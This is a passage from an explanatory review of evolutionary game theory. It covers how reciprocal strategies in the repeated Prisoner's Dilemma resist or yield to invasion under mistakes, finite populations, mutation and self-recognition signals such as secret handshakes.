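In large populations, the simulation spent almost all its time at Nash equilibria, but it kept moving between them, and cooperation repeatedly rose and collapsed. García and van Veelen described each population by the fewest strategies that made up 90 per cent of it, so that not every passing mutant counted as a change. They report that indirect invasions caused more than 80 per cent of the transitions out of equilibrium when the population was above 500, and up to 100 per cent when it was 1,000. In *Direct reciprocity in structured populations*, van Veelen, García and colleagues (2012) also allowed every finite-state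 automaton. They found perpetual oscillations, and repeated interaction alone did not produce a high level of cooperation.

These results show that the paths are easy enough to find in this setting, though another kind of mutation could make some paths more common than others. García and van Veelen argue that more intelligent strategies would not escape the cycles, because the theorem covers all deterministic rules, even those that no computer could run. They expect the level of cooperation to depend more on how strategies mutate than on how sophisticated the strategies are. However, the simulated players always carry out their strategies correctly, so many instructions go unused.

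### Mistakes that bring every instruction into use

If players sometimes defect or cooperate by accident, every sequence of moves occurs occasionally, so a mutant that responds badly to a rare sequence earns a lower payoff. Boyd's 1989 paper *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* showed that a pure strategy can be evolutionarily stable under these conditions if it is the best reply to itself after every possible sequence of moves.

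TFT fails this test. Suppose one of two TFT players defects by mistake at δ = 0.9. Under TFT, the other retaliates, and the two then take turns defecting. The retaliator gets 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, a discounted total of about 26.3, when ignoring the mistake would give it 30. ALLD passes, because a player whose partner will always defect does best to defect too, whatever has happened before.

A cooperative strategy can also pass. Win-Stay Lose-Shift (WSLS) cooperates in the first round, and then whenever both players made the same move in the previous round. With Axelrod's payoffs, it narrowly fails at δ = 0.9. Two WSLS players earn a discounted total of 30 each, but a player who defects once and then returns to WSLS gets 5, then 1, then 3 in every later round, for a discounted total of 5 + 0.9 + 24.3 = 30.2.

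If exploiting a cooperator earns 4 points instead of 5, the same defection yields 29.2 and is no longer worth it. After the players make different moves, WSLS has both defect once and then cooperate, which gives each of them 1 + 27 = 28. A player who cooperates when WSLS calls for that defection gets 0 + 0.9 × 28 = 25.2. WSLS is then the best reply to itself after every history.

Mistakes also stop ALLC from drifting into this population. The two strategies tie without mistakes, but after one accidental defection, WSLS keeps defecting against ALLC. The ALLC player then gets 0 in every round until another mistake, whereas a WSLS player could have expected 28 points. If one move in 1,000 goes wrong, this lowers ALLC's average score by about half a point per game. Instructions that players need only after several mistakes are much less protected, because those situations are rare.

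Stability also depends on whether partners move at the same time or take turns. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* examines strategies that remember only the previous round. If partners move at the same time, win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) is evolutionarily stable when cooperation is beneficial enough and mistakes are rare enough. If they take turns, every cooperative strategy that is a Nash equilibrium requires players to randomise after mutual defection, and none of these strategies is evolutionarily stable.

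Mistakes about what the partner did cause a further difficulty, because the two players may disagree about what happened. Game theorists have often modelled cooperation in this case with belief-free equilibria, in which a player's best move doesn't depend on what it thinks its partner has observed. Heller (2017) proves in *Instability of Belief-free Equilibria* that essentially none of these equilibria is evolutionarily stable. Mistakes can make some rules stable, but the stable rule may be ALLD, and more complicated kinds of error can make cooperative rules unstable.

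### The cost of complexity

Unused instructions would also matter if maintaining them reduced fitness. Binmore and Samuelson modelled this in 1992 by treating the simpler of two equally successful automata as fitter. This makes TFT less stable, because ALLC behaves the same way in a TFT population but needs one fewer state. If each state lowers the payoff by 0.1 points per game, ALLC earns 29.9 and TFT earns 29.8. Selection then removes the ability to retaliate, which might otherwise have lasted until chance removed it.

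A cooperative strategy can avoid this by using all its states in ordinary play. Suppose WSLS starts by defecting. Two such players use both states, defecting once and then cooperating for the rest of the game, and each earns 1 + 27 = 28 at δ = 0.9. If exploiting a cooperator earns 4 points, a mutant that keeps only the cooperative state earns 0 against this strategy, and one that keeps only the defecting state earns about 24.2. A small advantage from being simpler can't make up for either loss.

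Binmore and Samuelson concluded that stable automata must achieve full cooperation in the long run, but they assumed that players do not discount later rounds. *In and out of Equilibrium II* finds that with discounting and small positive complexity costs, ALLD is the only evolutionarily stable strategy with a uniform invasion barrier, meaning a single threshold share below which every invader fails. If the costs are small enough, indirect invasions can still occur through "almost neutral" mutants. Complexity costs remove some ties, but whether they favour cooperation depends on the rest of the model.

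### Weaker stability and the share each strategy needs

Another response is to require less than full evolutionary stability. The political scientists Jonathan Bendor and Piotr Swistak counted a strategy as stable even if it only ties with an invader, which corresponds to neutral stability. They also distinguished strategies that eliminate invaders from those that merely survive them, and invasions by one type from invasions by several. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no strategy in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma meets the most demanding conditions, while some strategy at every level of cooperation from 0 to 100 per cent meets the weakest.

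This helps reconcile Axelrod's claims for TFT with Boyd and Lorberbaum's theorem. If a few TF2T and STFT players enter a TFT population once, STFT dies out, TF2T stops gaining, and TFT keeps most of its share. If mutation keeps supplying STFT, TF2T keeps gaining and TFT eventually loses its majority.

Bendor and Swistak also compared the smallest share of the population that each strategy needs to resist invaders. ALLD needs a very large share. At δ = 0.9, TFT spreads against ALLD once TFT exceeds 1/17 of the population, so ALLD must make up at least 16/17, or about 94 per cent, to resist it.

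TFT needs a larger share against invaders that cooperate with each other than it does against ALLD. Suppose an invader defects in the first round, then cooperates if its partner also opened by defecting and otherwise keeps defecting. It earns 28 against its own kind and 14 against TFT, which earns 9 against it. TFT, with a share p, holds its ground if

30p + 9(1 − p) ≥ 14p + 28(1 − p),

which requires p to be at least 19/35, or about 54 per cent. As δ approaches 1, this figure approaches one half, while the share that ALLD needs approaches 100 per cent.

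Bendor and Swistak proved more generally that cooperative strategies that retaliate need the smallest share of the population to become stable, and that less efficient strategies need larger shares. This supports Axelrod's view that reciprocity has an evolutionary advantage. But strategies that earn the same payoff can still drift in, so a strategy that has the required share now may lose it later.

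### Partners and rivals

Hilbe, Chatterjee and Nowak, in *Partners and rivals in direct reciprocity*, call a strategy a partner if it cooperates fully with its own kind and ensures that an opponent who prevents full cooperation earns less than it would from cooperating. A rival ensures that its opponent never earns more than it does. When the game is likely to last and cooperation is valuable enough, TFT and WSLS are partners. ALLD is a rival. So are extortionate strategies, which can, for example, ensure that their gains above the mutual defection payoff are always twice their opponent's.

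Partners prevent an invader from earning more against them than they earn from each other, while rivals prevent it from outscoring them in a direct match. At δ = 0.9, ALLD beats TFT by 14 points to 9. That lead lets ALLD invade a population of two but not a large one, where TFT players mostly meet each other and earn 30. Hilbe and colleagues find that large populations and long games favour partners, while small populations and short games favour rivals.

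In a game with a finite expected length, no strategy can be both a partner and a rival, because a partner must never be the first to defect and a rival must never be the first to cooperate. If the game goes on forever and players value all rounds equally, the first round doesn't matter and tit-for-tat (TFT) is both. But when players make mistakes, two TFT players no longer cooperate fully with each other.

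Murase and Baek (2020), in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, looked for strategies that could do both despite rare mistakes. Their search covered every deterministic strategy that remembers the last three rounds, again without discounting. About 7 trillion of the 18 quintillion qualified, roughly one in 2.6 million. About 4.3 trillion of these also earn more than ALLC when playing against it, which helps prevent the drift that lets defectors in.

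The strategy CAPRI punishes an accidental defection by defecting once. A CAPRI player that made the mistake cooperates while being punished, and both players are cooperating again two rounds after the mistake. CAPRI also allows cooperation to restart after mutual defection, and defects in situations its other rules don't cover. Murase and Baek consider evolutionary stability too strong a requirement, and claim only that selection never makes a mutant more likely to replace CAPRI than chance alone would.

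### What persists

A population can keep behaving the same way after the rule that produced the behaviour has been replaced. García and van Veelen found that an equilibrium is typically followed by a series of mutants that earn the same payoff as the strategies they replace and all behave the same way among themselves. The behaviour changes only when a strategy arrives that can exploit the changed rule.

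Some kinds of behaviour are still more common than others over these cycles. *In and out of equilibrium* (2010) concludes that indirect invasions will make populations somewhat reciprocal and reasonably cooperative on average. Defectors can invade when cooperators stop responding to defection, and cooperative mutants can invade when the defectors around them would respond to cooperation. Reciprocity can therefore remain common over the long run even though no particular reciprocal strategy is safe from invasion.

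## Persistence in finite populations and under copying errors

The replicator equation assumes an infinite population, in which a strategy at a disadvantage can only decline. In a population of ten, such a strategy can gain a few copies by chance, and a better one can die out. If mutation keeps supplying rivals, one of them will eventually replace any resident strategy. Stability then depends on how likely replacement is and how long it takes.

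### The Moran process

The usual model of a finite population is the Moran process, which Patrick Moran proposed in 1958. In each step, one of the N players reproduces, with a probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a randomly chosen member of the population. Without mutation, one strategy eventually takes over the whole population, which biologists call fixation. The fixation probability, ρ, is the chance that a strategy starting with a single player reaches fixation. If all strategies are equally fit, each player has the same chance of becoming the ancestor of the whole later population, so ρ = 1/N. Selection favours a new strategy replacing the existing one when ρ is larger than 1/N.

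In 2004 Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues, in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, used this process to ask how reciprocity could get started among defectors. They set each player's fitness at 1 − w plus w times its average payoff, so w measures how strongly the game affects reproduction. Suppose there are i invaders, and let f_i be the fitness of an invader and g_i that of a resident. The number of invaders is then g_i/f_i times as likely to fall in the next step as to rise. Combining all the stages from 1 to N − 1 gives

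ρ = 1 / [ 1 + g₁/f₁ + (g₁g₂)/(f₁f₂) + … + (g₁g₂…g_(N−1))/(f₁f₂…f_(N−1)) ].

In a population of one TFT player and nine ALLD players, with δ = 0.9, Axelrod's payoffs and w = 1, the TFT player averages 9 points and the defectors about 10.4, so selection is against it. But if it happens to leave one copy before it dies, the two TFT players average 11.3 points and the eight defectors 10.9. The formula gives a single TFT player a 17 per cent chance of taking over, compared with 10 per cent for a neutral mutant.

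The result depends on the size of the population:

| Population size | Chance that one TFT player replaces ALLD | Chance for a neutral mutant |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39% | 50% |
| 10 | 17% | 10% |
| 100 | 4.2% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.07% | 0.1% |

In a population of two, the TFT player's only partner is also its only competitor, and cooperating in the first round helps that competitor. In a population of 1,000, TFT needs about 60 players before it earns more than ALLD, and it seldom reaches that number by chance because selection works against it until then. Consistent with this, Nowak and colleagues found that cooperation starts most easily in populations of intermediate size. The size at which a population becomes too large depends on w. At w = 0.01, selection against the first few TFT players is much weaker, and a lone TFT player's chance of taking over a population of 1,000 rises to about 0.5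 per cent, five times the chance under neutral drift.

Even where selection favours TFT, a lone TFT player's lineage usually dies out. In the population of 100, this happens about 96% of the time.

### Stability in a population of size N

An ordinary ESS only has to resist a small share of invaders. Nowak and colleagues require more of a strategy B in a population of N players. Selection must oppose invasion, so that a single A player has lower fitness than the residents, and it must also oppose replacement, so that ρ is below 1/N. With the usual payoffs (a and b to an A player who meets A or B, c and d to a B player who meets A or B), these conditions are

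b(N − 1) < c + d(N − 2)

a(N − 2) + b(2N − 1) < c(N + 1) + d(2N − 4).

The top line compares a lone A player, which meets only B players, with a B player, which meets one A player and N − 2 other B players. The bottom line is the replacement condition when w is small.

ALLD passes the invasion test against TFT at every population size. At δ = 0.9 it also passes the replacement test when N is 2 or 3, but fails it from N = 4 upwards. TFT passes both tests against ALLD from N = 3 upwards. So in all but the smallest populations, ALLD is an ESS against TFT in the traditional sense but is not protected against replacement by TFT.

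In very small populations, a strategy can also fail the traditional test and still be stable. Nowak and colleagues give an example in which B earns more than A against either partner, yet only A is stable when the population has 17 members or fewer, because harming a competitor is a large advantage when there are few of them. In *Evolutionary game dynamics in finite populations*, Taylor, Fudenberg and colleagues count eight ways in which selection can act on two strategies, compared with three in an infinite population.

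A resident strategy that is a strict best reply to itself is not guaranteed any fixed level of protection in a finite population. Suppose a mutant earns 9 against ALLD, as TFT does, but earns an enormous payoff against its own kind, while ALLD earns nothing against the mutant. Once there are two mutants, they are almost certain to take over, so the outcome depends almost entirely on the first step. At w = 1, the mutant's chance of taking over a large population therefore approaches 9/(9 + 10), or 47 per cent. For any fixed set of payoffs, though, the chance that a mutant replaces a strict equilibrium shrinks to zero as the population grows.

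### The one-third law

For large populations and small w, the replacement condition reduces to a simple rule. An invader's lead or deficit at the stage with i copies enters N − i of the products in the formula for ρ, so the early stages count most. Adding up the leads with these weights, and writing x for the invader's share, gives the condition

∫₀¹ (1 − x) [ (a − c)x + (b − d)(1 − x) ] dx > 0.

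The integral equals (a − c)/6 + (b − d)/3. It is positive when

a − c > 2(d − b).

If each strategy is the best reply to itself, this condition holds exactly when the threshold share above which A spreads is less than one third. Selection then favours a single A player replacing the whole population, even though it opposes that player at first.

For TFT against ALLD at δ = 0.9, the threshold is 1/17, far below one third. The threshold is below one third whenever δ is above two thirds, which means the game lasts more than three rounds on average. At δ = 0.6 the threshold is one half, so selection does not favour a lone TFT player.

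The rule also applies to Wakeley and Nowak's survival game. In the running example, the share that cooperators need falls from 59 per cent in a three-step game to 16 per cent in a four-step game, so adding a fourth step is enough for weak selection to favour a single cooperator in a large population of defectors.

### Cycles of cooperation and defection

How long a resident strategy lasts depends on how often rivals arise and how often they succeed. If one birth in 1,000 produces the rival strategy in a population of ten, a rival appears about once in 100 generations of ten births each. With w = 1, TFT takes about 590 generations on average to replace an ALLD population, while ALLD takes about 13,700 to replace a TFT population.

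Adding ALLC shortens the time a population spends at TFT, because each ALLC mutant has a 1/N chance of replacing TFT by drift, after which defectors can invade. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005) found in *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection* that finite populations cycle from ALLD to TFT to ALLC and back to ALLD. They also found that the population can spend almost all its time at TFT, even though ALLD is the only strict Nash equilibrium of the three.

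The fixation probabilities show how this happens. If mutations are so rare that one strategy takes over before the next mutant arrives, and every mutation is equally likely, the shares of time at δ = 0.9 and w = 1 are:

| Population size | TFT | ALLD | ALLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59% | 31% | 10% |
| 100 | 79% | 19% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 43% | 57% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | almost 0% | almost 100% | almost 0% |

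At N = 100, a defector that appears in an ALLC population has a 41 per cent chance of taking over, so ALLC never lasts long. A TFT player that appears among defectors has a 4.2 per cent chance. TFT is replaced mainly by ALLC through drift, and each ALLC mutant has a 1 per cent chance of taking over. Leaving TFT is the slowest step in the cycle, so the population usually plays TFT. As N grows, the chance of escaping from ALLD falls exponentially, while the chance of drifting away from TFT falls only as 1/N, so the population eventually gets stuck in ALLD instead.

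*Monotone imitation dynamics in large populations* (Fudenberg and Imhof, 2008) proves a similar result for a wide class of processes in which players copy successful strategies, with win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) added as a fourth strategy. If the number of rounds is fixed, a large enough population spends almost all its time at ALLD. But for any range of population sizes that starts high enough, if the game is long enough, the population spends about two thirds of its time at TFT and one third at WSLS, provided WSLS earns more against WSLS than ALLD does.

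The ratio is two to one because a WSLS population can turn into TFT by two routes, while a TFT population can turn into WSLS by only one. Each can drift into the other, or into ALLC, with probability 1/N. ALLD soon replaces ALLC, and TFT soon replaces ALLD, so the second route from WSLS to TFT runs through ALLC and ALLD. With Axelrod's payoffs, WSLS only ties with ALLD in the infinitely repeated game, and the population spends nearly all its time at TFT.

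TFT loses this advantage when players make mistakes. *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2007) studies an infinitely repeated game in which each player can pay a cost to give its partner a benefit, and occasionally makes the wrong move. Mistakes set off retaliation between TFT players but not between ALLC players, so selection helps ALLC replace TFT. If ALLD, TFT and ALLC are the only strategies, a large population spends almost all its time at ALLD.

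WSLS can recover from mistakes and also exploits ALLC. When it is added, the population settles on WSLS if the benefit is more than twice the cost, and otherwise on ALLD. These are the shares of time for 10,000 players:

| Benefit divided by cost | ALLD | TFT | WSLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 97.4% | 1.8% | 0.8% |
| 2.0 | 92.0% | 1.8% | 6.1% |
| 2.5 | 3.4% | 0.1% | 96.5% |
| 3.0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

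TFT does not last long and is almost absent from the table, but it still helps cooperation evolve. Without it, WSLS must replace ALLD directly, which requires a benefit at least three times the cost. TFT invades ALLD more easily, and WSLS can then take over.

### The replicator-mutator equation

The results so far assume that mutations arrive one at a time. If copying often goes wrong, several strategies are present at once, and each receives a steady supply of new players from the others. The replicator-mutator equation describes this in a large population. Let x_i be the share of strategy i, f_i its fitness, and Q_ji the probability that a copy of strategy j turns out as strategy i. With f̄ as the population's average fitness,

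dx_i/dt = Σ_j x_j f_j Q_ji − x_i f̄.

The sum counts all new players of strategy i, including those whose parents played something else. If copying is perfect, only the strategy's own offspring remain, and the equation becomes the ordinary replicator equation, x_i(f_i − f̄).

Copying errors can remove an equilibrium that selection alone would preserve. Suppose a large population contains only ALLD and TFT, fitness equals the payoff at δ = 0.9, and a fraction u of all copies turn into the other strategy. At u = 0.1 per cent, ALLD remains dominant and errors keep TFT at about 1.3 per cent of the population. Once u exceeds about 0.15 per cent, errors add TFT players faster than selection removes them, their share passes the threshold, and TFT takes over from any starting mixture. At u = 0.2 per cent, ALLD ends up at about 0.4 per cent of the population.

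In *Chaos and the evolution of cooperation*, Nowak and Sigmund (1993) found that small recurrent mutations can make the level of cooperation rise and fall unpredictably in a population that would otherwise have converged on an ESS, so mutation doesn't always lead to a steady mixture.

### When mutation raises cooperation

Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak (2023), in *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity*, studied frequent mutation in finite populations. Their simulated players usually imitate others who are doing well, but with a probability called the mutation rate, they adopt a random strategy instead. Earlier work, which mostly assumed very rare mutations, had suggested that players who remember only the previous round need a benefit of more than twice the cost to cooperate much. With 100 players who react only to their partner's last move, Tkadlec and colleagues found high cooperation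 at lower benefits too, and mutation rates between 1 and 3 per cent produced the most cooperation.

They traced the effect with just three strategies: ALLD, ALLC and generous Tit for Tat (GTFT), which always returns cooperation and forgives a defection with a fixed probability, here 10 per cent. The cost of cooperating was 70 per cent of the benefit. With mutation rates below about 0.4 per cent, nearly everyone defected nearly all the time. Between about 2.5 and 6 per cent, most players used GTFT and about 90 per cent of moves were cooperative. At still higher rates, cooperation fell again because selection had too little influence.

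Mutation helps GTFT in two ways. It keeps placing GTFT players among defectors, where they sometimes become numerous enough to spread. It also keeps placing defectors among cooperators, which gives GTFT an advantage over ALLC. Ordinary Tit for Tat (TFT) gains the same advantage. At δ = 0.9, TFT earns 9 points more than ALLC against a defector. If 2 per cent of the population defects, TFT therefore leads ALLC by 0.18 points per game, and selection maintains retaliation.

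When Tkadlec and colleagues replaced ALLC with a second copy of ALLD, cooperation stayed high at all sufficiently low mutation rates. This supports the explanation that rare mutation had harmed cooperation by allowing ALLC to drift in unopposed.

Boyd and Lorberbaum's theorem applies equally to cooperators and defectors, but Tkadlec and colleagues find that random mutation favours cooperation on balance. I think this depends heavily on which mutants appear. García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, dropped the usual assumption that every strategy is equally likely to mutate into any other. In their model of reciprocity, other plausible patterns of mutation led to less cooperation than the standard one. Tkadlec and colleagues' 2023 result held for several sets of strategies, and even when the variation in behaviour was not inherited, but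 this does not show how mutation works in any particular population.

### Survival of the flattest

Copying errors also favour strategies whose altered copies still work. Suppose a fast replicator makes 10 copies in the time a slow one makes 7. Any error ruins a copy of the fast type, but only one in four copies of the slow type that contain errors is ruined. If a tenth of copies contain errors, the fast type leaves 9 working copies and the slow type about 6.8. If half of copies contain errors, the fast type leaves 5 and the slow type about 6.1. The slow type leaves more working copies once errors affect more than about 36 per cent of copies.

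Claus Wilke and colleagues demonstrated this in 2001 with digital organisms, which are small computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete for processing time. They evolved two populations from each of 40 ancestors, one at four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the dominant program from the low-mutation population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. They then had the two programs in each of these 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. In every pair, the faster program won at low mutation rates and the slower one won when the rate was high enough.

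They called the result "survival of the flattest", after the picture of fitness as a landscape in which similar programs lie close together. The faster programs stood on high, narrow peaks, where a small change meant a steep drop in the rate of copying. The slower ones stood on lower, flatter ground. At high mutation rates, whole groups of related variants compete, and the group with the highest average rate of copying wins.

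Tolerance of copying errors preserves a lineage because enough of the altered descendants can still copy themselves. It doesn't repair the parent or help it live longer, and in these experiments the more tolerant programs copied themselves more slowly. Many descendants differ from their ancestor, so the original program isn't preserved exactly.

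## Strategies that recognise and favour their own kind

A strategy can protect its share of the population if its players treat one another better than they treat others. They need a way to recognise one another, such as a smell, an opening move or the text of a program. Recognition also helps a rare strategy get started, because its players can cooperate with the few copies they meet without letting everyone else exploit them. But a rival may evolve the same sign and take the benefits without giving any.

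### The secret handshake

The economist Arthur Robson set out the basic argument in *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (1990). He started with a coordination game, in which players do best by making the same choice. Suppose two players get 3 each if both choose X, 1 each if both choose Y, and nothing if they choose differently. A population in which everyone chooses Y is evolutionarily stable, because a lone X player gets 0 where the residents get 1. Robson's mutant gets round this as follows:

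1. It sends a costless signal that nobody in the population uses yet.
2. If its partner doesn't send the signal, it chooses Y and gets 1, like the residents.
3. If its partner sends the signal too, it chooses X, and both get 3.

When mutants make up a share s of the population, they average 3s + (1 − s), or 1 + 2s, while the residents still get 1. The mutants therefore spread from any starting share. Y looked stable only because the ESS test had left out players who could signal. Once the mutants have taken over, a player who fakes the signal by sending it and then choosing Y gets 0 instead of 3, so the improvement lasts.

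The argument works only if there is a signal that the residents ignore. If they happened to respond to it by choosing X, the mutants, who choose Y against them, would get 0. A resident's response to a signal that nobody sends can drift, like any other unused instruction.

In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, faking the signal does pay. With Axelrod's payoffs, the players earn:

| Payoff | against a defector | against a handshaker | against a mimic |
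|---|---|---|---|
| to a defector | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| to a handshaker | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| to a mimic | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Handshakers invade defectors just as they did in the coordination game. But a mimic sends the signal and defects against everyone. If handshakers make up a share s of the population and mimics a share m, handshakers average 1 + 2s − m and mimics 1 + 4s. Mimics average more in every mixture, so the handshakers die out, leaving only players who defect. The signal then no longer identifies cooperators. Robson concluded that a population can reach cooperation in this game only temporarily.

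A different signal can start the process again. *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma* (Wiseman and Yilankaya, 1999) studies the resulting cycle when signalling reduces the sender's payoff. If the reduction is k points, handshakers average 1 + 2s − k, so they spread among defectors only once their share, s, exceeds k/2. When k is 0.1, that threshold is 5 per cent. The reduction also makes old signals die out, because a mimic with no handshakers left to exploit earns less than a defector who doesn't signal.

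In an earlier version of their paper, Wiseman and Yilankaya reported that cooperation occurs half the time on average as the mutation rate approaches zero. One would expect that figure if a single mutation ended each phase and both kinds of mutant were equally likely. In the published version, *Cooperation, secret handshakes, and imitation in the prisoners' dilemma* (2001), they claim only that cooperation occurs a positive fraction of the time. To their surprise, raising the payoff for exploiting a cooperator sometimes increased cooperation in both versions. *Coevolution of Cooperation, Preferences, and Cooperative Signals in Social Dilemmas* (2019) likewise finds that cooperation can persist as a repeating cycle when players differ in their preferences and signals.

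Robson was much more optimistic about the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where he thought his argument made the evolution of cooperation "ultimately inevitable". Suppose handshakers always defect against players who don't signal and play Tit for Tat (TFT) with those who do. At δ = 0.9, handshakers earn 30 with each other and 10 against always-defect (ALLD), so they can invade ALLD however rare they are, whereas ordinary TFT needs 1/17 of the population. A mimic now earns only 14 against a handshaker, because the handshaker retaliates. This explains how cooperation could start, but cooperation isn't permanent, because handshakers who have lost the instruction to retaliate can still drift in, and mimics can then exploit them.

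### Green-beard genes

Biologists call the secret handshake the green-beard effect. In 1964 William Hamilton imagined a gene that gives its carriers a visible trait and makes them help anyone else with the trait. Richard Dawkins later pictured the trait as a green beard.

Suppose players meet at random, and when two bearded players meet, each gives the other b extra offspring and has c fewer of its own. If a share p of the population has the gene, a carrier gains p(b − c) and a non-carrier gains nothing. The gene therefore spreads whenever b is greater than c, even among strangers. By contrast, carriers who help everyone they meet need relatives nearby under Hamilton's rule, because otherwise much of their help goes to non-carriers. But a mutant that grows the beard and doesn't help gains pb, more than the helpers' p(b − c).

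Green beards should therefore last longest where evolution can't easily separate the sign from the behaviour. In the slime mould *Dictyostelium discoideum*, starving cells stream together, and some die to form a stalk that lifts the others as spores. One gene makes a protein on the cell surface that binds to the same protein on other cells. David Queller and colleagues reported in 2003 that cells with this gene pulled each other into the group and tended to leave cells without it behind. A cell can't display the protein without also sticking to the others, because the same molecule provides both the sign and the help.

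Laurent Keller and Kenneth Ross reported in 1998 that, in fire ant colonies with several queens, workers carrying a particular genetic variant kill egg-laying queens that lack it, apparently recognising them by smell. The variant belongs to a long stretch of chromosome whose genes almost always pass to offspring together, so a queen rarely inherits the smell that protects her without the other genes in that stretch.

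Computer models that leave out mimics can make tags look more reliable than they are. In 2001 Rick Riolo, Michael Cohen and Robert Axelrod simulated players who donated to anyone whose tag was similar enough to their own, and found high levels of donation without reciprocity. Gilbert Roberts and Thomas Sherratt objected that players with identical tags had to donate to each other. When they allowed players to refuse, cooperation no longer evolved.

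### What a costly opening must earn back

In a repeated game, strategies can use their opening moves to recognise their own kind. Collective Strategy, a program designed for evolutionary contests, cooperates in the first round and defects in the second. If its partner has done the same, it cooperates until the partner defects. Otherwise it defects for the rest of the game.

The defection in the opening costs two copies 2 points each in the second round, or 1.8 points after allowing for the chance that the game has already ended. At δ = 0.9 each therefore earns 3 + 0.9 + 24.3 = 28.2, compared with 30 for two TFT players. Against other strategies the totals are:

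| Opponent | Collective Strategy earns | Opponent earns |
|---|---|---|
| Itself | 28.2 | 28.2 |
| TFT | 15.6 | 11.1 |
| ALLD | 9 | 14 |
| Always-cooperate (ALLC) | 48 | 3 |

Collective Strategy gives up 1.8 points but is protected against ALLC, which can drift into a TFT population. An ALLC player in a Collective Strategy population fails the test in the second round and earns 3 points, while the residents earn 28.2.

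Collective Strategy's disadvantage relative to TFT is larger in short games. It resists ALLD only if δ is above about 0.62, while TFT needs δ above one half. At δ = 0.9 the difference is small, and Collective Strategy spreads against ALLD once it makes up 6.6 per cent of the population, compared with 5.9 per cent for TFT.

Invading a cooperative population is much harder. A lone Collective Strategy player among TFT players earns 15.6 points while they earn 30, because the early defection in its opening ruins what would have been a cooperative partnership. The same opening protects the strategy when it is common, but Collective Strategy players must make up about 46 per cent of the population to gain on the TFT players.

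A mimic that performs the opening and then always defects earns about 15.2 points against Collective Strategy, so it can't invade either. But another mutant can perform the opening and then always cooperate with any partner that matched it. This unguarded version earns exactly what the residents earn, so it can drift in, because residents never need to retaliate against each other for defecting after the opening. A mimic earns 44.4 points against the unguarded version, and mimics can invade once that version exceeds 4/9 of the population, the same threshold as for ALLC in a TFT population.

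### Strategies that evolved a handshake

Such openings can evolve without a designer. In *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2017) paired 164 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in every possible combination. They ran each pair through the Moran process in populations of 2 to 14 until a single strategy remained.

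Three of the strategies, TF1, TF2 and TF3, were finite-state machines that Knight and colleagues had evolved for this contest. In each training run, a candidate machine began with half the population and one of 150 opponents had the other half. An evolutionary algorithm ran for fewer than 50 generations, keeping and varying the candidates that took over most often. The procedure did not directly reward recognition, but two of the three machines developed a handshake. TF1 cooperates twice, defects, and then cooperates with partners that opened the same way. TF2 cooperates and then defects, and two TF2 players defect once more before settling into cooperation.

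These results are for a population of 14 and are averaged over all opponents. If the strategies were equally fit, 13 residents would resist a single invader 92.9 per cent of the time.

| Strategy | Handshake | Chance that 13 residents defeat one invader | Rank as an invader, out of 164 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Strategy | designed | 99.8% | 23 |
| TF1 | evolved | 99.7% | 46 |
| TF2 | evolved | 99.5% | 30 |
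| Handshake | designed | 98.1% | 49 |
| TF3 | none | 95.9% | 16 |

Collective Strategy, TF1 and TF2 resisted invasion better than all the other strategies. Handshake resembles Collective Strategy, but after a successful opening it keeps cooperating even if its partner defects. An invader defeated Handshake about 1.9 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.2 per cent for Collective Strategy.

The best invader was a finite-state machine trained to earn a high total score in tournaments. A single copy took over a population of 14 in 21 per cent of cases on average, compared with 7 per cent for a player only as fit as the rest of the population. The top invaders in the larger populations generally never defected first, because an invader mostly meets other strategies and needs to cooperate with them. Knight and colleagues suggest that a strategy that knew its share of the population could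 do better by cooperating while rare and adopting a handshake once common.

The timing of the defection also matters. Knight and colleagues point out that some opponents punish a first-round defection especially hard, so it is better to cooperate first and signal later. Opening with only cooperation loses no payoff, but it can't distinguish a copy from any other strategy that opens the same way.

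This is good evidence that self-recognition helps a common strategy resist a broad range of opponents. It is weaker evidence of evolutionary stability, because the contests included no mutation, so no mimic of a particular handshake could evolve. The players also made no mistakes. Knight and colleagues warn that noise could make handshakes brittle, though they note that an error-correcting handshake can work well even in noisy games. TF3, the only one of the three machines trained with noise (1 per cent of moves), developed no handshake. But it also had half as many states as the other two and trained in a smaller population, so we can't tell whether noise was the reason.

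### Why extortion fails against its own copies

In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson described a class of rules called zero-determinant strategies, which can fix a relationship between the two players' average payoffs whatever the opponent does. Some of these strategies are extortionate: they hold the player's surplus over the mutual-defection payoff at a fixed multiple of the opponent's surplus. If the multiple is 2, the opponent does best by always cooperating, which earns it an average of 2.25 points a round while the extortioner averages 3.5. Press and Dyson suggested that such strategies would dominate any opponent that evolves to raise its own score.

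Two extortioners who meet average only 1 point each, the payoff for mutual defection. Each one's gain over that payoff must be twice the other's, which is possible only if both gains are zero. A lone ALLC player among extortioners averages 2.25 points, so ALLC can invade. In a mixture of these two strategies, extortioners settle at 2/7 of the population.

In *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, Adami and Hintze (2012) found the same weakness in a strategy that holds its opponent's average at 2 points. Against win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS), it averages about 2.45 points to its opponent's 2, so it wins in the long run. But two copies of it also hold each other to 2, while two WSLS players average 3 each. WSLS therefore drives it out from any starting mixture, and also did so in their simulations with 1,024 players.

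Adami and Hintze then gave the strategy a tag, so that it could cooperate with its own kind and control only strangers. Two copies now averaged 3 points. Against ALLD the tagged strategy averaged 0.75 and its opponent 2, while two ALLD players got 1 each. By the threshold formula, it spreads once its share exceeds

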